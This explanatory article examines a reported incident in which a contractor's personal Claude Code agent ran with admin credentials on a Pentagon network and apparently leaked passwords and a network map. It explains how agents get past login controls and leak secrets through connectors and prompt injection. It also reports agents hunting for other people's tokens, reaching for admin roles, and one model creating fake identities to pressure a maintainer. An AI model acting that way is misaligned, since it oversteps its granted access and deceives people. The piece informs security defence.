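# The Accenture Contractor Who Reportedly Connected a Personal Claude Code Agent to a Pentagon Network

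## What was reported, and what has been confirmed

On 29 October 2026, WIRED magazine published an article by Vittoria Elliott about an employee of the consulting firm Accenture working on an assignment for the US Defense Department (also known as the Pentagon, and called the Department of War by the Trump administration). According to Elliott's unnamed sources, the employee connected a Pentagon computer system to a personal Claude Code account. Claude Code is a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software. The tool reportedly ran on the Pentagon's unclassified network for two months, and it appears to have sent login details and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an investigation found the allegations to be without merit.

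By 6 December 2026, no independent confirmation, correction or follow-up had surfaced, and all the later coverage went back to Elliott's magazine article. *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026), the main account in the trade press, states that the outlet had not independently verified the story. *Один сотрудник, один агент, 2 месяца и административные права* (Antipov, 2026), the latest dated account, appeared on a Russian security news site on 2 November and added no new witnesses. Parts of Elliott's reporting are much better supported than others.

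### The network, the data and the tool

The system runs on NIPRNet (Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network), the Defense Department's network for unclassified information, which connects to the internet through guarded gateways. Employees and contractors use it for email and web browsing, according to *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), from the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网). Secret material travels on a separate network called SIPRNet, and top-secret material on another called JWICS. Both are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet. A personal Claude Code account could not have worked on either, because the tool has to reach an AI model on outside servers.

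NIPRNet reportedly holds controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not classified but which agencies must protect and review before release. Cyberpresso's *An Accenture Contractor Reportedly Let a Personal Claude Agent Loose* relays WIRED's examples of this broad category, which include the propulsion of nuclear submarines, the locations and amounts of radioactive material, critical infrastructure, and weak points that terrorists with chemical or biological weapons could exploit. None of the accounts specifies which kinds of CUI this system held, and none reports that the agent sent out any of the documents stored there. The agent appears to have sent out credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a system who is acting) and the map.

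Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI model that writes code, runs commands, edits files and calls outside tools to finish a task. An ordinary chatbot leaves the user to decide whether to run the code it writes, but a coding agent runs the code itself, reads the result and picks the next step, often for many steps with nobody watching. People can use Claude Code through a personal subscription or an account that their organisation manages. The Accenture employee reportedly used a personal account, which would have put the agent outside the contracts and controls of both Accenture and the government.

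Reports differ on what sort of environment the agent was working in. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) places it in a "production environment", while Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026), the fullest English account, uses the term "coding environment". A production environment is the live system that people rely on, as opposed to a copy used for building and testing. A bad command in a test copy may waste a developer's afternoon, while the same command in production affects everyone who uses the system. Both terms could be right, since a platform on which several agencies build software is a live system for the people who build there. But they suggest different amounts of damage from a mistake, and nobody has publicly established which fits better.

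### The events in order

A source told WIRED that the employee wanted to automate writing code and starting cloud servers, which are computers in a data centre that a developer can switch on by command. To do this, the employee connected the personal Claude Code account to a centralised system that several intelligence agencies use.

The employee then gave the agent their own login credentials, the source said. The credentials provided administrative access, which is permission to change a system and its settings, and let the agent bypass the security controls that the normal login process enforces. The agent wrote code and saved it into the system. Cyberpresso adds that it committed the code (recorded the change in a shared code base) under the employee's identity, so the records would presumably list the employee as the author of the agent's work.

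The agent also needed the internet for its tasks. While connecting, it appears to have sent the employee's credentials, passwords and a map of NIPRNet to a third-party website. 凤凰网 reports that this happened when the agent connected to external tools. WIRED withheld the site's name to avoid exposing the system further, but reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that catalogues software flaws, had flagged the site as high risk. A flaw in the site could let hackers steal credentials by injecting instructions into an AI coding agent.

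As Cyberpresso points out, nothing establishes that attackers exploited the flaw, and the exact cause of the transfer is unclear. The agent may simply have passed the data along while using a tool. The accounts also don't indicate how much of NIPRNet, which spans the whole department, the "map" covered. A diagram of the few servers around one system would be a far smaller loss than a plan of the network.

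The agent ran for two months before it was identified and, in wording that Bot Mutiny relays, "the vulnerability patched". A patch normally repairs faulty software, but the reported problem was an agent with an administrator's login and a connection to a risky website. The fix could have meant cutting off the agent, blocking the site, changing the passwords or several of these. Whether the passwords were changed matters most for judging the remaining danger, because a copied password keeps working until somebody changes it.

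Sources told WIRED that Accenture staff did not at first treat the matter as severe or urgent, and that the company did not initially report it to the government. Federal contractors reportedly have 72 hours to report an incident. It is not known whether or when Accenture later reported this one. Accenture says it met all its legal and contractual obligations.

A Defense Department spokesperson told WIRED only that the department does not comment on the state of its systems and networks. The department could say that whether or not anything had happened, so the reply is not evidence for or against the story.

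### How well each claim is supported

WIRED attributed its account of most of the events to unnamed sources. It described the most alarming event, the transmission, in its own hedged words. The named experts discussed what such an event could lead to or would require.

| Claim | Support | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An Accenture employee connected a Pentagon system to a personal Claude Code account | Unnamed sources | Accenture says the allegations are without merit |
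| The employee handed over login credentials to automate coding and server set-up | An unnamed source | Apparently one person's account |
| The agent gained administrative access and got around login controls | The same unnamed source | No public technical record |
| The agent saved code into the system | WIRED, with no separate source in later accounts | Nothing on what the code did |
| The agent sent credentials, passwords and a network map to an outside website | WIRED's hedged wording ("appears") | Cause and extent unclear |
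| NIST had flagged the website as high risk | WIRED | Readers cannot check, since WIRED withheld the name |
| The agent ran for two months, "earlier this year" | Unnamed sources | No start or end date |
| Somebody found the agent and fixed the vulnerability | WIRED, with no separate source in later accounts | No finder, method or description of the fix |
| Accenture did not at first tell the government | Unnamed sources | Accenture says it met its obligations |
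| An incident like this would need reporting | A named speaker, Matt Triner | Assumes that the description is accurate |
| Tampered code could travel from NIPRNet to classified networks | A named speaker, Jake Williams | A possibility, not a reported event |
| Somebody misused the data | Nothing | A source said its fate is unknown |
| Hackers entered a classified network | Nothing | Accounts say there is no evidence of it |

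Triner founded Hunter Strategy, an IT consulting company in Washington, and Williams is a former National Security Agency hacker who teaches at the security advisory firm IANS. Both are qualified to judge the events as WIRED described them, but neither has claimed to have seen them, so their comments do not confirm that the events happened.

The number of sources with direct knowledge is also uncertain. WIRED attributes the failure to report to "sources", but the handing over of credentials to only "a source". One source asked for anonymity because they were not authorised to speak to the press, which is a common reason, but readers can't tell from it whether the person saw the events or heard about them from a colleague. The source also called the affair "100 percent a national security threat" and complained of a "cavalier attitude". A source with strong feelings can still be accurate,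 but those feelings are a reason to want documentary evidence. Bot Mutiny, 凤凰网 and Cyberpresso all retell the article at length, and none of them mentions a log, an email or an incident report that WIRED had seen.

The story's specific details lend it some credibility. People inventing or garbling a breach might not think of a particular website with a particular NIST warning, and WIRED's decision to withhold the site's name suggests that its editors took the danger seriously. The connection to a personal account seems more likely than the transmission, because sources told WIRED that the connection happened, while WIRED said only that the transmission "appears" to have happened.

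WIRED also mentions another Accenture case, which readers could easily mistake for corroboration. DiMolfetta (2026), in *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach*, reported on 6 October on an intrusion at the FBI that may have exposed sensitive details about its staff. The bureau's cyber chief blamed a contractor who had not installed an available security fix. The hacking group ShinyHunters got in through that gap, and the FBI removed the contractor. The case involves a different agency, a different failure and no coding agent, so it is not evidence for or against the NIPRNet events. It does illustrate what confirmation would look like, because a senior FBI official acknowledged the breach and gave a cause, which nobody in the Defense Department has done for the NIPRNet events.

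### What is missing

The only date given for the events is "earlier this year", which could mean any period of about two months between January and October 2026. The dates matter because the rules on contractors and on Claude were changing during the year. For example, WIRED cited a Federal Register document from June 2026 for the 72-hour duty. Without start and end dates, outsiders can't say with confidence which rules were in force when the employee made the connection or when somebody discovered it.

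WIRED also does not name the system or the intelligence agencies that use it. It may have had good reason to leave these out, but without them outsiders cannot look up the contract, the system's security requirements or the office responsible for it.

The accounts also omit which Claude model the agent ran on and what permissions the employee set. Claude Code can run on different models, which vary in how well they resist instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file. The permissions would matter at least as much, because requiring the agent to ask before each command gives the user a chance to stop a bad one, and blanket approval removes that chance.

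Perhaps the most important gap is who discovered the agent. If the Pentagon's own network defenders found it, part of the government knew from the first day, and Accenture's alleged silence would mean something different. Accenture staff were reportedly slow to treat the matter as urgent, which suggests that the company knew early and possibly that its own people made the discovery. This is an inference from the order of events, and no source has said it on the record.

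A source told WIRED that it is unclear what happened to the data after it left and whether the outside service still holds it, according to 凤凰网. Antipov also says it is unknown whether anyone was able to use the data. The absence of known misuse is mildly reassuring at best, because someone who logs in with valid credentials looks like the legitimate user and could go unnoticed for a long time.

### How the coverage hardened

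Within two days of WIRED's report, some outlets were presenting its hedged claims as fact. WIRED had reported that the employee set up a tool and that the tool appears to have sent the data. On 30 October, the technology site TechRadar published *It's 100 percent a national security threat* by Collins (2026), under a headline in which the contractor connected an agent to the network "and then sent data to a high-risk website". The headline drops the word "appears" and makes the contractor the one who sent the data, so a reader who saw nothing else would picture a person deliberately passing Pentagon data to an outside site.

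A Russian-language story published the same day by a Ukrainian news site, *ИИ-агент получил права администратора в сети Пентагона*, departed further from WIRED's reporting. Its second headline translates as "Pentagon contractor let AI into secret data", which contradicts the article's own correct description of NIPRNet as a network for non-secret information. The article also presents the transmission as fact and calls the map "detailed", a description not found in the fuller accounts of WIRED's article.

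InternetUA's *Claude з правами адміна* (2026), published in Ukrainian the next day, makes the same unqualified claim and also describes the map as "detailed". It credits the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which cited WIRED. The two Ukrainian stories match almost sentence by sentence, so they probably both originate from that agency report. Someone who searched for the story on 31 October would have found outlets in at least four languages describing a leak, but all of them depended on Elliott's sources.

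Some headlines were more certain than the articles under them. 凤凰网 stated in its headline, without qualification, that a banned AI had run for two months in the US military's network, but its article says that the agent "seemingly" sent the data and that nothing shows hackers entering classified systems. Constantin used "appears" throughout, and the headline on the page ends with "WIRED reports", but the title shown with the link on social media omits those two words.

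Some reports were still hedged despite being later and further from the source. On 1 November, after all the reports already mentioned, IBTimes UK used "allegedly", "reportedly" and "appears" in its headline and standfirst. A day later, Antipov wrote in Russian that passwords "could" have gone to an outside site and that the contractor had "presumably" handed over the credentials.

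## What it means to give a coding agent your login

WIRED's source said that the employee's credentials gave the agent an administrator's powers and got it past the usual login checks. That could describe a break-in, or it could describe ordinary use of a coding agent in an administrator's terminal, the window where a user types commands to a computer. To judge between the two, a reader needs to know something about how Claude Code runs commands and what a system checks when somebody logs in.

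### From a request to a command

Claude Code consists of an AI model on outside servers and a program on the user's own computer. The model only produces text. The program, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes as a layer around the model, turns some of that text into actions. The two work in a cycle, which Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* sets out in detail:

1. The user types a request. The program sends it to the model, along with standing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far.
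2. The model replies with text, a request to use a tool, or both. A tool request might name a file to read or a command to run.
3. The program checks the request against the user's permission settings, and then allows it, refuses it or asks the user.
4. If the action may go ahead, the program carries it out on the user's computer.
5. The program sends the output back to the model. After a refusal it sends a rejection message, and the model usually tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.
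6. The model reads the result and requests the next action. The cycle ends when the model replies without requesting a tool.

In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, then reruns the tests and reports that they pass. A larger job can take dozens of actions, and Anthropic warns that an agent with no limit on its rounds can run for a long time on an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase".

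The fourth step matters most for the Pentagon story. Anthropic says the agent can access the user's terminal, which it describes as "any command you could run". The computer treats Claude Code like any other program the user starts, so the agent can use the user's files, saved passwords and open connections, as well as any administrator privileges the user has in that terminal.

### When the agent has to ask

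In Manual mode, the most cautious everyday setting, Claude Code shows the user most commands before running them. The user can approve the command, reject it, or approve it and tell the program not to ask again. For a shell command (one typed into the terminal), the last choice saves a rule that also covers later sessions in the same code repository, according to Anthropic's guide to permissions. Users can also write their own rules to allow an action, require the program to ask first, or forbid an action, and a rule that forbids an action always overrides the others. The program enforces these rules, not the model, so typing "never touch the live system" into the conversation influences what the model tries but does not create a rule.

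Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six settings, which differ in how much the agent can do without a question.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Reading project files and a fixed set of read-only commands | The program asks |
| Accept edits | The same, plus editing, moving and deleting files in the working folder | The program asks |
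| Plan | Reading and research, with no edits to the source code | The user approves a plan first |
| Auto | Most actions, many of them after a second AI model has reviewed them | The second model blocks what it judges risky |
| Don't ask | Read-only actions and whatever the user approved in advance | The program refuses |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few destructive deletions and the user's own rules can still stop it |

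Claude Code's default mode changed during 2026, so the dates missing from WIRED's story matter here too. When Anthropic announced auto mode on 24 March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the default was still Manual mode, which asks before every file change and shell command. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If the agent's two months ended before then, a personal account would have started in Manual mode unless the employee had changed the setting.

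Many users do change it. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Users who see the questions approve 97% of them. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one routine question with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more questions.

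Anthropic was making the case for its own feature, and the testers had no real systems at stake, so a Pentagon administrator might well do better. Still, the decline over a session is a bad sign for anyone who plans to supervise an agent for two months by approving its actions. Auto mode also fails to catch some actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which it let through 17% of 52 real actions where the agent had overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

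An organisation that manages its employees' copies of Claude Code can switch off bypass mode or auto mode. With a personal account on a computer without such settings, the employee alone would have decided how often the agent had to ask for permission.

Permission modes determine when the agent stops to ask for approval, but they don't reduce the rights of the account it uses. Once a command goes ahead, only those rights, or some barrier around the computer, restrict what the command can do.

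### Whose name the system records

Delegated access means that one party acts in a system with another's authority. An assistant who answers a manager's email has delegated access to the mailbox. The manager could share a password or ask the IT department to let the assistant send email on the manager's behalf. The emails might be identical, but the mail system can distinguish the two people only in the second case.

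A coding agent can have delegated access in two ways. It can use a person's credentials, as the Accenture employee's agent reportedly did, or it can have its own identity, with limited rights and a record of the person it works for. Organisations have also long used service accounts, which belong to a conventional program, such as a nightly backup, rather than to a person.

| | Borrowed personal login | Agent with its own identity | Service account |
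| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the system can see | The person's name on every action | The agent's name, ideally with the person's name beside it | The name of the program or job |
| What its owners can limit | Only the person's rights as a whole | The agent's rights alone, for example to one project or one kind of action | The rights that the fixed job needs |
| How they revoke access | Cancel every credential the person shared, which also disrupts the person's own work | Disable the agent and leave the person alone | Disable the account, which stops every program that relies on it |

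Service accounts are for software that works unattended, such as a backup program. A backup program follows the same steps every night, so its owners can work out in advance which rights it needs, and any departure looks odd. An agent can also work unattended, but it chooses its steps as it goes. If it inherits an account set up for a predictable script, it may use that account's rights in ways nobody considered.

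Giving an agent its own account lets the system's owners limit its access and lets investigators later tell which actions were the agent's. A borrowed login offers neither benefit, though it is the quickest option to set up because the person can do it alone in a few minutes. A separate account doesn't by itself make an agent safe, since an agent with full administrative rights can delete as much as an administrator can.

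### How a login gets past the card reader

No public account describes how the Pentagon system's login works or which credentials the agent held. This section explains how such systems generally work, but the actual arrangement may have been different.

The agent's reported administrative access probably came from the employee's account. Permissions belong to accounts, so if the employee's account could change settings and start servers, any program using it could do the same. The agent would not have needed to exploit a flaw or raise its own privileges. This fits the source's reported statement that handing over the credentials gave the agent this access.

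Defense Department staff and contractors normally log in with a smart card, whose chip holds a private key (a long secret number that never leaves the chip). The user puts the card in a reader and types a PIN to unlock it. The system sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses the private key to compute a signature for that number. The system checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not produce them, and confirms that the certificate linking the public key to the user's name is still valid. Someone who records the exchange gains little, because the next login uses a new random number.

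Another common two-factor login method combines a password with a short code from a phone. The phone and the system share a secret, and each computes the code from that secret and the current time. The code typically changes every 30 seconds, so a thief who steals only the password or only an old code can't get in.

Both methods show that someone had the right object at login. So that users don't have to log in again for every click, the system then issues a session token, a string of characters that the browser or command-line tool attaches to each later request. Until the token expires, the system generally treats requests that carry it as coming from the user. An agent working in a terminal where the user has already logged in can often use the live session without seeing a password.

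Unattended programs need a credential that lasts longer, because no one is there to insert a card. Cloud services therefore let users create access keys, and code repositories accept similar keys for saving code. The user logs in properly once to create or register the key, which may then work for months without a card or login code. Some older or internal services accept a password alone. Even with a smart card, a program that has the PIN and runs on the same computer may be able to get a signature from the chip while the card is in the reader.

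Any of these would fit the source's description of an agent that bypassed the normal login controls, and so would the more troubling possibility that somebody had switched a control off. Two reported details favour reusable secrets over a single live session. According to the wording Bot Mutiny relays, the agent appears to have sent out "passwords" as well as login credentials, so it apparently had some. It also reportedly ran for two months, while session tokens usually expire within hours or days, so either the employee kept logging in for the agent or it had a longer-lasting credential.

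### An invented example

Suppose an administrator named Dana Reyes works for a contractor and pays for a personal Claude Code subscription. Dana uses a smart card to log in to a work computer and a cloud service, then opens a terminal and asks the agent to start a test server and save the setup code in the team's repository.

The agent proposes a command that lists the existing servers, and Dana approves it. It then proposes creating a key for the new server and, after that, starting the server, and Dana approves both. The agent writes the set-up code, commits it, sends it to the shared repository and reports that it has finished. The job involved five credentials, and Dana used only the smart card by hand that morning.

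| Credential | Where it is | What it opens | Name in the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smart card and PIN | The card's chip and Dana's memory | The work computer and the cloud service's login page | Dana Reyes |
| Claude Code login token | The computer's password store or a file in Dana's home folder | The AI model | Dana's personal account, in Anthropic's records |
| Cloud session token | A file in Dana's home folder | The commands that list and start servers | Dana Reyes |
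| Repository key | Another file in Dana's home folder | The team's shared code | Dana Reyes |
| New server's key | The project folder, where the agent created it | The new server | "admin", a generic account |

Nearly everything in the employer's records appears under Dana's name, and the new server's log contains no person's name. The repository may contain a small trace of the agent, because Claude Code can add a line to a commit that credits Claude as co-author. But Anthropic lets users remove that line, and the repository checks Dana's key before accepting the code.

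The best record of who did what is on Dana's computer. Claude Code saves every message, action and result there as plain text, so an investigator could distinguish what Dana typed from the commands the agent ran. If the agent displayed a password, the record may include it too.

At five o'clock the cloud session expires and the agent's next command fails. Dana wants the work to continue overnight, so Dana creates an access key that lasts a year and saves it in a settings file in the project folder. The smart card system is still intact, but the cloud service accepts the key in place of the card, so the agent can start servers at three in the morning while the card is in a drawer at home.

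The access is also harder to revoke now. If the employer cancels Dana's card the following week, the access key, the repository key and the new server's key may keep working until somebody finds and deletes each one. If the employer had created a separate identity for the agent, called "reyes-build-agent", with permission to start small test servers and write to one repository, it could have disabled that identity without cancelling Dana's card.

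### Authority the agent was handed

So far Dana's agent has only done what Dana asked, with credentials Dana supplied. Suppose that at five o'clock it had responded to the expired session by searching the computer, finding a colleague's access key in a shared folder and using it. The agent would have exceeded its instructions. The cloud service would still have accepted the key, because it can check whether a key is valid but not what Dana wanted.

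Real agents have done similar things. Anthropic describes one that met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching through settings and files for other access tokens. Another uploaded an engineer's token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic also reports a later case in which an employee asked for read-only access to billing records and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, which auto mode blocked. Nobody has reported an agent seeking administrative access on its own initiative like this in the Pentagon case.

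Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and do more than the user would approve, as the agent that hunted for tokens did. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared server is a test copy. It may fall for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though the company wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time.

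According to WIRED's sources, the employee supplied both the login and the task, and the agent worked on that task. Whether the employee was allowed to lend the login depends on the rules for contractors, not on how the agent behaved. Nothing reported shows Claude pursuing its own aims or looking for credentials the employee had not provided. By contrast, in a July 2026 test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Incident Report* found that nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone.

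The apparent transfer to the outside website is harder to classify because the public accounts don't contain enough detail to show why it happened. The employee might have set up a tool that sent the data as part of its normal operation, in which case the agent stayed within its instructions. The agent might also have exceeded its instructions to finish the task, made a mistake, or followed instructions planted in text it read.

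## How a coding agent can send secrets to an outside website

WIRED reported that the agent appears to have "sent" passwords and a network map. That wording could describe a disclosure, an accidental leak or a theft. A disclosure happens whenever information reaches someone who was not supposed to have it. An accidental leak is a disclosure nobody intended, like an email to the wrong address. In a theft, somebody deliberately takes the information without permission.

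If the employee had chosen an outside tool that needs a password, the agent would have sent the password on purpose, and the question would be whether the employee had permission to disclose it. If the agent had attached a file of passwords to a request that didn't need them, it would have sent them by accident. If the agent had sent the passwords because it followed an instruction that an attacker planted on a web page, the attacker would have stolen them. From the outside, all three could look like the same encrypted request from the same computer to the same website.

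A coding agent can leak secrets through its ordinary traffic with the company that runs the model, through a request to an outside tool, or through prompt injection.

### Ordinary traffic to Anthropic

The model runs on remote servers, so all of the user's prompts and the model's outputs travel over the network, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. The results of commands do too. If the agent opens a settings file that contains a password, the program sends the password to Anthropic's servers, because the model can't read the file otherwise. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the traffic in transit, but Anthropic receives readable text.

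An agent that worked on the Pentagon system for two months would therefore have sent Anthropic a good deal of material from it, even if it had never contacted the third-party website. The type of account determines how long Anthropic keeps such material and whether it trains models on it. *How long do you store my data?* gives Anthropic's terms for personal accounts, and *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives its terms for businesses.

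| | Personal account (Free, Pro, Max) | Commercial account (Team, Enterprise, API) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on coding sessions | Yes, if the account's model-improvement setting is on | No, unless the customer chooses to provide data |
| Usual retention | 30 days with the setting off, up to five years with it on | 30 days as standard, though sessions saved in some products stay until the customer deletes them |
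| Option to have nothing stored | Not offered | Available to some customers by agreement |
| Sessions flagged as breaking the usage policy | Up to two years, and seven for the scores that flagged them | The same |
| Feedback that the user submits | Five years | Five years |

Anthropic describes the training setting for personal accounts in two ways. Its privacy policy of 8 July 2026 allows training "unless you opt out", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic's page about connections to outside services says that training on consumer data requires an explicit opt-in. Either way, the employee's setting would have decided whether material from a Pentagon system could enter a training set. Even if a user opts out, the July policy lets Anthropic use conversations that its safety systems flag.

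A commercial account would also have sent the data outside the Pentagon's network, but under a contract the employer had negotiated, with no training on the data by default and, for some customers, no storage after the reply. Since 9 June 2026, the no-storage option has excluded Anthropic's most capable models, the Mythos class, whose prompts and outputs Anthropic keeps for 30 days on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives safety review as the reason.

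Claude Code also sends Anthropic statistics on speed and usage, which contain no code or file paths, and reports its own errors to Sentry, an outside error-tracking service. Submitting a feedback report sends the full conversation, including code. Users who answer a satisfaction survey may also be asked to share the session's transcript. If they agree, the program removes keys and tokens that match known patterns but uploads file contents unchanged, so it could upload an ordinary password in a settings file.

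Anthropic is probably not the unnamed website. WIRED named Anthropic throughout the article and asked it for comment, so WIRED had no reason to hide the name in one sentence. More likely, Anthropic received data from the system as part of the agent's normal work, and the website was a separate recipient. The press accounts focus on the website, but a department that wanted its data back would have to ask about both.

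### A request to an outside tool

Coding agents are more useful when they can work with outside services, such as a cloud host, a bug tracker or a document store. They usually do this through a connector, which is software that gives the agent a set of actions it can take on the service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for messages between an AI model and its tools. The software on the tool's side is called an MCP server.

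The agent uses a connector much as it uses the terminal, and whatever the model puts in a request leaves the computer. Under Anthropic's July policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, Claude may send the user's inputs, its own outputs and instructions to the third-party service, which "receives this data directly and processes it according to its own privacy policy". Some connections last until the user disconnects them. The policy also makes users responsible for having the authority to grant access. Anthropic says in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that it added these details because Claude increasingly carries out longer tasks with outside apps.

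Credentials can end up in such a request without any bad intent. A service that starts servers for someone needs a key to that person's cloud account, so the agent sends the key by design. In other cases, the agent sends more than the service needs. For example, Dana Reyes, the invented administrator, saved a year-long access key in a settings file. When a new server fails to start, Dana's agent sends that file to an outside service that checks such files for errors. The service finds a misplaced comma, but it has also received the access key and a list of the servers, with their addresses and the connections between them.

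That one request contains both kinds of data in WIRED's report, a credential and something a reporter could fairly call a map of the network. The agent was doing its job, and no attack was involved. Whether the real transfer happened this way is unknown, but an agent could send such a map without having surveyed the network or drawn a diagram of it, because files that describe how to set up servers often contain much of the same information.

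Connectors have several safeguards, but all of them leave gaps. For remote connectors, Anthropic encrypts the stored access tokens and deletes them when the user disconnects. This protects the tokens, but not a password that the model copies into a request. A token may also grant more access than necessary, because if a connector does not specify which permissions it needs, Claude requests those that the service's login system publishes.

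Claude Code also asks the user to confirm that a new MCP server is trustworthy, but Anthropic notes that this check is off when the program runs non-interactively, as it does in unattended scripts. The company reviews connectors before listing them in its directory, but it does not manage any MCP servers or audit their security. An employer could have approved a short list of connectors in advance, while someone using a personal account would have had to judge each service alone.

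### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a model receives everything as text. The user's request, a web page, a comment in a code file and the reply from a connector all enter the same conversation, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions from its user and which are material to read. Developers train models to tell them apart, but nothing strictly enforces the separation.

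To steal secrets through a coding agent, an attacker needs the agent to read text the attacker can influence, have access to the secrets, and be able to send data out. An administrator's agent with internet access can easily meet all three conditions. The attacker doesn't need a login because the agent already has one.

Removing any one of the conditions blocks the theft, and Claude Code's defences mostly work on the first and the last. When the agent fetches a web page, the program processes it in a separate conversation so that its text does not go straight into the main one. Anthropic says that in manual mode, users must approve common commands that fetch material from the web and most tools that use the network. Users can also run commands in a sandbox, which limits access to files and network connections. The built-in tool for fetching pages checks each site's name against a blocklist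 that Anthropic maintains, but the check applies only to that tool, so it would not stop a connector from contacting the same site.

Anthropic acknowledges that "no system is completely immune to all attacks" and warns in its guide to connectors that servers that fetch outside content can expose users to prompt injection. In a test, auto mode missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to send data out. The test began with an agent already trying to send the data, so it did not measure how often prompt injection persuades an agent to try.

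An attack that rarely works on a single attempt could still succeed against an agent that runs for two months. If planted text worked 1% of the time and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one wording will probably resist close copies, though a persistent attacker can keep changing the wording. The risk also depends on how many attempts the agent encounters, and an agent that reads only its own team's files may encounter none.

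### What the NIST flag probably means

The "high risk" flag that WIRED reported concerns a prompt injection flaw in the website. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws. Each entry has a CVE number that identifies it and may have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In the two current versions of CVSS, a score of 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and a score of 9.0 or above is "critical".

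WIRED most likely meant that the software behind the website has an entry in this database with a high score. This is an inference, because WIRED did not cite an entry. But the database rates flaws in software, not the trustworthiness of websites or their owners, and WIRED's one-line description of the flaw resembles the summary such an entry would contain. If so, "high risk" is a loose version of "high severity".

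NIST states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". NIST's scores cover only the built-in characteristics of a flaw, not whether attackers are using it or how much damage it would do to a particular organisation. When a software maker withholds details, NIST assumes the worst, and it gives a flaw with no published details the maximum score of 10. A high score is therefore a reason to install the repair quickly, but it does not show that the site was malicious, that the flaw was still open when the agent connected, or that anyone exploited it.

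The score on NIST's website may not be NIST's own. NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that it would no longer routinely add its own score when the organisation submitting a flaw had already provided one. Submissions to the database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, but it now lists many others without further analysis. With so many entries, a one-line description is a poor basis for guessing which site WIRED meant.

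The flag adds some reason for concern, because publishing a flaw alerts attackers as well as users. Mike Riemer, chief technology officer of the security company Ivanti, told VentureBeat (2026) that attackers have exploited known flaws in decoy systems on Microsoft's Azure cloud in under 90 seconds. Decoys are deliberately exposed to attract attacks, so the figure is a poor guide to the odds for any one website. But if the flaw was public and unrepaired during the agent's two months, attackers would have had plenty of time to find it.

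### Other cases, and how often secrets leak

Coding tools have leaked credentials in other cases, and the better-documented ones mostly involve malicious software rather than a tricked model. In June 2026, The Next Web reported in *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* that a companion tool for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had been sending its users' login tokens to an outside domain for a month. The code that did this was only in the version on npm, a public library of packages that developers install. A person responding on behalf of the tool said that no credentials had gone to third parties, but did not explain why the tool needed the tokens. The 29,000 weekly downloads probably represent far fewer victims, since one developer or automated system can download the same package many times.

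A month earlier, an employee of GitHub, the code-hosting company, installed a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. The attackers copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, and the company confirmed on 20 May that they had got in through the extension. According to The Next Web, the attack, attributed to a group called TeamPCP, also collected credentials from password vaults, Amazon cloud accounts and Claude Code's settings. VentureBeat reported that Changpeng Zhao, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, advised anyone with secrets in a private repository to change them immediately.

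A case known as GitLost relied mainly on prompt injection. Planted instructions led an agent to use the repository access it already had, so no one had to steal a password. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, concluded that the injection started the incident but that the agent's excessive access determined how much the attacker could reach. Its analysis suggests giving agents less access, which would also limit the harm from an accidental leak.

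These cases show what can happen, but they differ too much from the Pentagon story to reveal much about what happened there. In the Codex and GitHub cases, somebody had built software to take credentials. Nobody has reported such software on the Pentagon system, and according to WIRED, the agent itself sent the data. Still, the cases raise the possibility that a tool installed beside the agent sent the data without the model's involvement, which the word "agent" tends to obscure.

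GitGuardian searches public commits on GitHub for hardcoded secrets, meaning passwords and keys written directly into the code. It found about 28.65 million new ones in 2025, up 34% from 2024, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026). The total in 2021 was 11 million. Leaked secrets for AI services grew faster than the rest, by 81%. Commits co-authored by an AI assistant were twice as likely to leak a secret.

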